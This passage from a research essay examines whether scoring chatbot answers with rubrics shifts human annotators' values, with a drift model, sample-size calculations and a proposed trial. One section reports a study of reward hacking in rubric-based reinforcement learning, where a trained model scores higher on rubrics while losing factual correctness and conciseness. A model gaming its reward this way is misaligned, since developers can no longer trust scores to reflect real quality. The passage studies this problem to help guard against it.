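But a rubric can misstate what its designer wants. Suppose the designer of the tomato rubric forgot to list candour, but would prefer response B after reading both. An annotator who has internalised the rubric repeats that omission in her own judgments instead of judging as the designer would. She also has no reason to ask about answers like B in the chat room, where the designer might have discovered the mistake.

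Other developers have wanted annotators' own judgements as evidence. Anthropic left its early crowdworkers to interpret helpfulness and harmlessness for themselves, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Condorcet's jury theorem gives that hope a mathematical basis. It shows that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. But annotators who have all internalised the same rubric miss the same things, so their mistakes no longer cancel out.

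Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a similar argument about annotators under psychological strain. Variation around a stable preference averages out as the dataset grows, but a lasting shift in one direction remains, even if the annotators never influence one another. This holds whether the shift comes from strain, as they suspect, or from a rubric.

How much internalisation matters depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. If they measure whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine, an annotator whose training taught her to catch errors provides better evidence than before. But her reaction to a song lyric is evidence of whether people find it offensive only because she is one of those people. Once a client's guidelines have changed that reaction, it shows less about what the community thinks.

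Internalisation does most damage where annotators have the authority to decide how an AI should behave. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a "mini-legislature" whose claim to decide rests on being a random or representative sample of the public. He suggests the role for politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on a disputed election. If months of scoring move the whole group's values towards the client's, the group still matches the population in age, sex and nationality, but its votes increasingly reflect the client's view.

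Coyne considers it flatly inconsistent to treat annotators as both an authority and an extension of the developer. Developers who select annotators for agreement, calibrate them with worked examples and overrule them when they deviate suppress the independence that gives the annotators authority. Annotators who internalise the rubric could lose that independence without anyone overruling them. The developer might then credit the public with a decision that was largely the developer's own, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

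Representatives may legitimately change their minds. A member who comes to prefer A after hearing a good argument for practical steps is still exercising her own judgment, but a month of counting steps doesn't give her an argument for preferring A.

Developers often leave the annotators' role unclear. In its InstructGPT instructions, OpenAI asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whether annotators should apply the company's sense of these words, the community's or their own. A developer that hasn't decided this can't tell whether internalisation would help or harm its project.

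### When the change would be an improvement

The best argument for internalisation is that a good rubric contains knowledge that annotators lack. Studies of AI judges, language models that score other models' answers, offer some support for this. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, a rubric raised the correlation between an AI judge's scores and experts' grades from 0.204 to 0.627. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) found that rubrics helped small judge models the most, bringing their accuracy closer to that of large ones. A novice annotator may benefit by a similar amount.

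A shared standard can also make the training data more consistent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, reports that mixing response pairs labelled according to opposite preferences led the models to learn spurious patterns, such as favouring a particular text format. Clear annotation protocols improved the models on every benchmark tested.

However, annotators who merely comply with a rubric provide these benefits too. Internalisation adds something only when the rubric is absent, as when an annotator who once learned to check doses notices a dangerous one in a project where annotators only have to pick the better answer. This is more likely to be valuable in fields with settled standards. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had AI judges recall relevant expert knowledge before they wrote and applied a rubric. The correlation between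 the judges' scores rose by 0.22 for educational writing and 0.27 for academic writing, but fell by 0.06 for literature, where experts have less to agree on.

### How a majority can change sides

A simple model shows how a partial loss of interest in candour could reverse a group's verdict. Suppose an annotator can choose freely between A and B, and the chance that she prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·Δx + λ·b·Δz)))

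Here Δx is A's lead in the qualities the rubric scores, and Δz is its lead in those the rubric leaves out. The weights a and b are how much the annotator cared about the scored and unscored qualities before the project, respectively, and λ is the fraction of b that remains. Suppose a and b are both 1, and A leads by 0.5 on the rubric's qualities and trails by 1 on candour.

| λ | a·Δx + λ·b·Δz | Chance of preferring A |
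|---|---|---|
| 1 (candour matters as much as before) | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 0 (candour no longer matters) | 0.5 | 62% |

The majority changes sides when λ falls below 0.5. Nobody has to start disliking candour, or even become indifferent to it.

A rubric that ignores candour sets λ to 0 while the annotator is applying it, whatever she believes. If she is only complying, λ returns to 1 when the developer next asks for her own preference, and the developer can use her answers to find what the rubric left out. If she has internalised the rubric, λ stays low and the developer loses that way of finding omissions.

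Adding annotators makes the problem worse. With 25 independent annotators at λ = 1, a majority chooses A about one time in ten. At λ = 0.3, a majority chooses A about seven times in ten with 25 annotators and more than eight times in ten with 101. The larger group makes the developer more confident in a verdict that the annotators would have rejected before the project.

The reward model then learns a different trade-off between the two kinds of quality. To make up for losing one unit of candour, an answer has to gain one unit of rubric quality when λ is 1, but only 0.3 units when λ is 0.3. A language model trained on that second reward will give up candour for small gains in steps and explanations, even when answering questions that no annotator saw.

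The change would have to be widespread to reverse the verdict. If some annotators stay at λ = 1 and the rest fall to 0.3, about 71% of all annotators must change before A wins a majority. A smaller share would still narrow B's lead, and the reward model learns from the size of that lead as well as its direction.

These values of λ are invented, and nobody has measured λ in annotators. But researchers can estimate the weights people give to features of a response. Hou and colleagues fitted a more elaborate version of this equation to 12,249 human choices between answers to scientific questions. Increasing an answer's lead in source diversity by one standard deviation raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in its lead in number of citations lowered that chance by 3.5 points. The 17-point change between λ = 1 and λ = 0.3 is large compared with these effects,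 so the example shows how a reversal could happen but not how likely one is.

### Why the developer might not notice

Suppose the developer trains a new model that answers like A and asks the same annotators to compare it with an older one that answers like B. At λ = 0.3, they prefer the new model 55% of the time, and the developer releases it. Gardeners who never saw the rubric, and still give candour its full weight, would have preferred it only 38% of the time. Testing the reward model on new choices from the same annotators wouldn't reveal the problem, because those choices also give candour too little weight.

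Crowdworkers have similarly copied patterns from their instructions into the questions they wrote for language models. In the 14 datasets that Parmar and colleagues examined, the most common pattern in each set of instructions appeared in an average of 59% of the training questions and 62% of the test questions. Smaller models scored about 7% lower on test questions without the pattern, so their scores on the full tests overstated their ability. For larger models, the difference averaged about 3% and varied between datasets. The workers may have copied the examples without changing their views, but the test data still had the same bias as the training data.

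A better check uses an outcome that doesn't depend on the annotators' opinions. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) compared scores on a rubric for sales conversations with whether customers bought anything. One of the rubric's dimensions, how well the chatbot remembered the context, had no association with sales. The paper attributes this to the dimension being irrelevant to sales, rather than to the judge measuring it badly. For the gardener's question, the equivalent outcome would be whether her plants recovered. For many questions people ask chatbots, developers can't observe such an outcome.

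### Agreement as a misleading sign

Developers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good data, but it may mean only that the annotators followed the same instructions. Röttger and colleagues asked 60 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement was 0.20 among those who gave their personal view, 0.15 among those given just a short definition, and 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines. The detailed guidelines led people to apply the same definition of hate speech, but their agreement doesn't show that the definition was a good one.

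If annotators internalise a rubric, their agreement could stay high after the rubric is gone. Suppose response A leads response B by 2 on the rubric's qualities and trails by 1 on candour. Half of the annotators ignore candour (b = 0) and choose A 88% of the time. The other half care about it a lot (b = 4) and choose B 88% of the time. Two random annotators will agree half of the time. If everyone stops considering candour, they all choose A 88% of the time and agreement rises to 79%, which makes the data look cleaner.

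Studies of AI judges show that they can agree more with each other without becoming more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five AI judges disagreed most. For news summaries, this raised the judges' agreement with each other by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but did not detectably change their agreement with human experts. On two other datasets, it had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

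Song and colleagues found that AI judges hardly agreed when each wrote its own rubric. Giving them the same five headings, such as content and style, with no further criteria, restored 62% of their total agreement. In one case, two judges praised the confident presentation of a business pitch for a private school-tutoring company in China and scored it 9.9 and 9.3 out of 10, although China had banned such companies in 2021.

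AI judges don't have careers or habits, so these experiments cannot show what happens to people, but they do show that a shared rubric can produce consensus on its own. Coyne accepts agreement as a check on annotators who extend a designer's judgment or report facts, but not on those who represent the public or its preferences, because we should expect those annotators to differ. If their agreement rises during a project, the developer has reason to suspect that they have become less representative.

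### When a model applies the rubric

Some developers now have a language model apply the rubric. In the method that Gunjal and colleagues call Rubrics as Rewards, each prompt has its own rubric, which a judge model applies. An answer's reward is its score as a share of the maximum:

Reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Under the tomato rubric, A would score 0.9 and B 0.5. During training, the language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. On a set of 1,000 medical conversations, the best version scored 0.319, 28% higher than the 0.249 for a model trained on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A model trained with a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer scored 0.316.

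People no longer have to score thousands of answers, so they have less chance to form habits. Scale AI, the company behind the method, describes the human role as changing "from a simple preference labeler to an expert architect of the evaluation criteria". In the experiments, though, language models wrote the rubrics, typically 7 to 20 criteria each, based on reference answers from human experts or stronger models.

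The method removes the risk of internalisation among scorers, but it can produce the same result directly. A judge that only adds up points gives candour no weight from the start, as if λ were 0. The best version of Rubrics as Rewards was less rigid. Its judge read the criteria and then gave an overall mark, which leaves some room for qualities that aren't on the list. Adding up the weights from the same rubrics scored only 0.298.

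Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens to the qualities a rubric omits. They trained a small language model with rubric rewards, then used three stronger models as judges to compare its medical answers with those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, they rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

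Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by emphasising what an answer includes. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. A rubric's author can easily list what an answer should contain, but not every way it could be misleading or overconfident. The tomato rubric has the same imbalance, since 9 of its 10 points are for things an answer includes. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and all the judges were AI models, so people might not share their preference for the original answers.

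Several methods from 2026 are meant to make such rewards harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step. This varies which of the listed qualities count, but can't add one that the rubric's author forgot. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Such repairs could add a criterion for candour if the person or system reviewing the answers recognises A's overconfidence as a fault.

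No fixed list of criteria can be safe for every purpose. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that for any finite set of criteria, there is some possible standard of quality that doesn't correlate with its scores. The proof concerns the worst case, and a careful rubric for gardening advice could still come close to what gardeners want.

### The rubric's authors

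Rubric rewards therefore move much of the risk to the people who write and check the criteria. One rubric author can matter more than one annotator, because a rubric applies to every answer to its prompt and there may be nobody to outvote its author. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), scores for one case ranged from 0% to 100% among human annotators who used different rubrics.

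Rubric authors are probably less likely than annotators to form habits. The professionals behind PRBench, for example, wrote only about six rubrics each. Writing criteria also makes people think about what matters, and those who then grade real answers often revise their lists. An author who spends months turning good answers into checkable items could still come to overlook qualities that are hard to check, though no study has tested this.

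Losing that sensitivity would be harmful, because human authors seem to contribute most where a rubric is hardest to write. *RubricBench* (2026) found a 27% gap in accuracy between judgments based on human-written rubrics and those based on model-written ones. According to Chen and colleagues, model-written rubrics tend to focus on surface features such as format and length and neglect unstated requirements such as safety. Gunjal and colleagues found that adding model-written warnings about common faults made little difference to training. They suggest that anticipating such faults often takes human intuition and expertise.

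The gap between clinicians and model-written rubrics may be closing. In the early experiments of *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians agreed with one another more than with the rubrics. In later ones, individual clinicians agreed with the rubrics at least as much as with one another, though partly because agreement among the clinicians had fallen.

As models write more of the criteria, people increasingly check criteria instead of writing them, which brings back some of the repetition of annotation. A checker who has approved hundreds of lists of criteria that reward causes, steps and explanations may not notice that anything is missing from the tomato rubric.

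## How could one test whether a rubric has changed an annotator's values?

Existing studies each provide part of a test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to learn one of two rules for judging, or neither, but they also reworded the question to suit each rule. Markiewicz and colleagues had annotators relabel the same texts after weeks of work, but had no comparison group. A research group could combine the two designs and also record what annotators choose freely after the job ends.

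*Incidental exposure to hedonic and healthy food features affects food preferences* (Dutriaux, Papies and colleagues, 2021) comes close to such a test. Participants saw 48 foods in what looked like a consumer survey. One randomly chosen group marked which pleasurable features each food had, another marked healthy features, and a third did neither. A day later, everyone rated how much they would want to eat each food at a particular meal. Across two preregistered experiments with 617 people, marking pleasurable features affected most people's preferences, while marking healthy ones mainly affected people with a high body mass index. So checking items against a supplied list can influence what people want after the list is gone, at least for a day. An annotation trial would have to follow people for much longer.

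### Two opposed rubrics

The trial would recruit people who have never annotated and randomly assign them to three groups. The steps group scores gardening advice with the tomato rubric. The candour group scores the same responses with a rubric that awards most points for naming other possible causes, admitting doubt and suggesting a check. The third group gives each response an overall score without any criteria. Everyone scores 300 responses over three weeks. Reviewers correct annotators in the first two groups when they depart from their rubric, because feedback has the most evidence behind it of the ways a rubric might change an annotator.

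Practice, fatigue and reading hundreds of chatbot answers should affect both rubric groups alike. If the steps group later chooses responses like A more often than the candour group, the rubrics and the corrections that came with them are the likely cause. The no-rubric group helps show which rubric changed people's choices, though that comparison is less exact because reviewers cannot correct people who have no standard to follow.

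### What the annotators would choose

Everyone chooses freely between the two responses in each of 20 pairs before the work, the day after it and eight weeks later. As with A and B, one response has more practical steps and the other is more candid. They answer the same question every time, such as "Which answer would you rather receive?" The researchers pilot the pairs and select those on which untrained people split about evenly, which leaves room for choices to shift in either direction.

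Such a test also has to control for response length. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more comparisons in which the weaker answer had been regenerated to reverse which of the two was longer. Similarly, the candid response could be the longer one in half of the trial's pairs.

Each session uses new pairs, in an order that varies between annotators, plus a few repeated pairs to measure inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend using small sets of repeated items. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of annotators' inconsistency, so researchers could not avoid the problem by selecting annotators for these traits.

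The drift model showed that gaining an interest in practical steps can look the same as losing interest in candour, so a second set of pairs tests for each separately. In ten of these pairs, the two responses would earn equal points under the tomato rubric, but only one is candid. In another ten, the responses are equally candid, but only one gives practical steps.

Some pairs in the later sessions concern a subject nobody scored, such as bicycle repair. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiment, only the simpler of the two rules carried over to a new setting. The trial's two rubrics should therefore be about equally easy to apply. Otherwise, the steps rubric's effect might last longer just because steps are easy to count.

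The final session has two parts, one on the employer's platform and one run by a university team with no visible link to the employer. The team invites the same people to a study of how they choose advice. Participants judge pairs like the earlier ones, and also ask a question of their own and pick which of two answers to keep. They agree at the start of the experiment to let other researchers contact them. Afterwards, they learn of the team's link to the employer and can withdraw their data.

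### Telling two kinds of capture apart

Only wholesale capture, in Nguyen's sense, changes how people describe their values, so the trial has to record stated values as well as choices. After making their choices, participants would say in their own words what makes advice good, then divide 100 points among ten qualities. Unlike the list in Ballard's repeated survey, this one has to include qualities missing from both rubrics. An annotator who still gives candour 30 points but now chooses A over B far more often shows the pattern of application capture.

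Some annotators may use the rubric only as a rule of thumb, which is not capture. To identify them, the university team asks all annotators to consider what a reader would do next with each answer, and then to judge some of the pairs again. The team prompts everyone, whatever they chose the first time, because questioning only those who picked A would suggest that A was wrong. The no-rubric group shows how much the prompt alone changes choices.

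Annotators' explanations deserve less weight than their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI responses and then justify each choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected response as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected. Annotators' confidence is no more reliable than their explanations. Among Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators, average confidence rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5, but agreement with one another barely increased.

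### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference between 50% of choices for A in one group and 60% in another. If every choice were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The proportions p₁ and p₂ are 0.5 and 0.6. 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384 choices per group.

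But 20 choices by one person are not independent, because someone who likes candour in one pair will tend to like it in the next. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect, for students taught in the same group. It applies equally to choices made by the same person:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

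Here m is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's choices. With 20 choices per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The trial then needs 384 × 4.8 = 1,843 choices from 93 people in each group.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, but that range is for people in the same group, and one person's choices may resemble each other more closely. A pilot should measure the correlation, because the number of people needed depends heavily on it.

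| Choices per person | People per group if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73 | 108 | 177 |
| 20 | 56 | 93 | 166 |
| 40 | 48 | 85 | 160 |

Asking each person for more choices soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.2, the trial would need 77 people per group even if each made an unlimited number of choices. The baseline session could reduce that number by letting researchers adjust for each person's initial preferences. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that adjusted formulas exist for baseline measurements and dropout.

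Ninety-three people per group are enough to compare the two rubrics with each other, but may be too few to compare either rubric with no rubric. If one rubric raises choices for A by 5 points and the other lowers them by 5, the rubric groups differ by 10 points, but each differs from the no-rubric group by only 5. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 375 people per group. The researchers should therefore specify in advance that their main comparison is between the two rubric groups' choices in the university's study.

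### People who leave

If a quarter of participants drop out, the trial has to start with 124 people per group to finish with 93. Paying each of the 372 participants $15 an hour for ten hours of scoring and two hours of testing would cost about $67,000, not counting reviewers' and researchers' time. For comparison, Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time in JudgmentBench at $48,500.

Dropout can also bias the result, because annotators who dislike a rubric may be the first to quit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced participants who misunderstood the task or paid too little attention, and had the replacements judge the same pairs. Replacing people who quit a three-week job would gradually fill the group with those who tolerate the rubric. Researchers testing a rubric should instead invite everyone to the later sessions, including people who stopped scoring, pay them separately for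 attending, and analyse them in their original groups.

Some people will still be missing, but the researchers can calculate how much that matters. Suppose 31 of the 124 people in the steps group are missing, and the rest choose A 60% of the time, compared with 50% in the candour group. For the whole steps group to match that 50%, the missing people would have to choose A only 20% of the time. The researchers could use those people's baseline choices to judge whether that is plausible.

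### People who guess the aim

An annotator who works out what the researchers expect might give the expected answer to help them, or the opposite one to prove them wrong. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, tested for this by telling some of their 2,252 participants what the researchers predicted. In one experiment, people split $1 with a stranger. When the researchers said they expected generosity, the share of participants who believed this was the hypothesis rose from 14% to 57%, but average giving rose only from 32 to 35 cents, which was not a statistically significant difference.

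Woodley and colleagues conclude that such effects are typically smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. That is reassuring but not sufficient for this trial, because an effect just under that limit could account for nearly all of a shift from 50% to 60%, which is about 0.22 standard deviations by their conversion. Their best estimate across the three experiments, 0.07 standard deviations, would move choices only from 50% to 53%.

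Direct requests pose a greater risk of bias. In earlier experiments that Woodley and colleagues review, telling people "You will do us a favor if you do X" shifted behaviour in economic games by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations, although a later study found small and inconsistent effects. An annotator might treat any question from a former employer as such a request, which is another reason for a separate team to run the final test. At the end, that team should ask participants what they thought the study was about, and check whether the result holds among those who didn't guess its purpose. The main analysis should include everyone, because the rubric itself may affect who guesses.

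### What each result would mean

The table gives the most likely interpretation of each pattern. Unless otherwise noted, a difference means the steps group chooses A more often than the candour group does.

| Result | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|
| No difference at any session | Compliance, or an effect too small to detect |
| A difference the day after the work, but none eight weeks later | Short-lived carry-over |
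| A lasting difference on the employer's platform only | A standard that people apply in their role as annotators |
| A difference in the university's study that disappears on reflection | Habit |
| A difference there that survives reflection, with stated values unchanged | Application capture |
| A difference there that survives reflection, with stated values changed to match | Wholesale capture |
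| Different stated values, but the same choices | New vocabulary, or a wish to please |
| Both rubric groups move the same way relative to the no-rubric group | An effect of scoring by criteria or of being corrected, whatever the rubric rewards |

A lasting difference could still be an improvement, as long as the steps group keeps picking the candid response when both responses earn the same rubric points.

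A rise in the average rate of choosing A from 50% to 60% could mean that everyone moved a little, or that a fifth of the group now chooses A every time while the rest haven't changed. The second is closer to capture, since Nguyen's definition requires the outside measure to dominate a person's reasoning. The researchers should therefore also report how many people went from choosing A in about half of the pairs to nearly all of them.

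Finding no difference would not rule out a small effect. With 93 people per group, even if the measured difference were zero, the true difference could be as large as about 7 percentage points in either direction. A null result after ten hours of scoring would also be weak evidence about the effect on people who use similar rubrics for years.

### What a data project can do now

A project that cannot run a trial can still mix unaided comparisons into its scoring. For example, on every tenth task, annotators could choose between two responses they have not scored, with a promise that no reviewer will mark the choice right or wrong. JudgmentBench shows that this is practical. At the lawyers' median speeds, 1,000 rubric scores would take about 79 hours, and 100 comparisons would add about three more. However, the choices are noisy. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers'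 choices only 66.2% of the time, so a project should look at totals rather than individual answers. The comparisons can reveal what a rubric omits, but no one has tested whether they also help annotators keep their own standards.

Annotators who have never seen the rubric can check the trained model or a sample of the data. If their preferences differ from those of experienced annotators, either the work has changed the experienced group or people with certain preferences were more likely to stay. Detecting a 10-point gap again takes about 93 people in each group, and at the lawyers' speed the newcomers would need about 60 hours in total to make their choices.

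Newcomers may lack skill, though. Markiewicz and colleagues gave a language model 30 labelled examples from either before or after the annotators' main work, then tested it on the main dataset. Its overlap with the annotators' labels was 0.521 with the earlier examples and 0.536 with the later ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Since the same people had labelled the main dataset, the small gain could reflect their shared habits as well as their competence. Fresh annotators are therefore most useful for questions of preference, and experienced ones for questions of fact.

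Ballard proposes a scoring platform that shows raters one category at a time in random order, so that no category always comes first. She did not test it, and her evidence that order affects beliefs is weak. Shuffling might spread attention more evenly across the listed criteria, but it cannot draw attention to candour if the rubric omits it. It would also disrupt the routine that makes annotators fast, and nobody has measured how much this would slow them down.

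Rotating annotators between rubrics with different emphases could prevent any one rubric from becoming a habit. The GlobalLogic raters' complaints about changing guidelines make this plausible, but no one seems to have tested it. The drawbacks are easier to predict, since each change requires new calibration, which typically takes about two hours for essay raters, and annotators may confuse one rubric with another. Unclear instructions make the work harder. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, 56% of annotators with clear rules said the instructions had helped a lot, compared with 40% with incomplete rules and 43% with vague standards.

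Finally, a project can give annotators a field for anything important that the rubric misses. An experiment by Joe, Harmes and Hickerson, described in *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, suggests that annotators would notice such things. Eight faculty experts and eight undergraduates scored speeches with a rubric of 39 features. At first the undergraduates kept to the rubric more consistently than the experts, but over time they paid more attention to things it left out, such as the speaker's use of note cards. This is also evidence that novices don't simply absorb whatever rubric they use.

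Inviting such comments need not make scores less consistent. In a 2012 study by Harsch and Martin, 13 novice raters helped revise a scale's wording during two months of training, and their agreement rose when they used the revised version. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes a procedure that takes only two to four hours, though its author has not tested it formally. Trainees judge an essay before they see the rubric, write each thing they notice on a sticky note, and then match the notes to the rubric's descriptions. A note that matches none of them may point to something the rubric omits.

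Wu's results suggest asking annotators for comments while both responses are still on the screen, since people readily explain choices they did not make. Even then, a blank comment field would be poor evidence that the rubric is complete. An annotator who has stopped noticing candour will not report that it is missing, so the project should compare her comments with those of new annotators.
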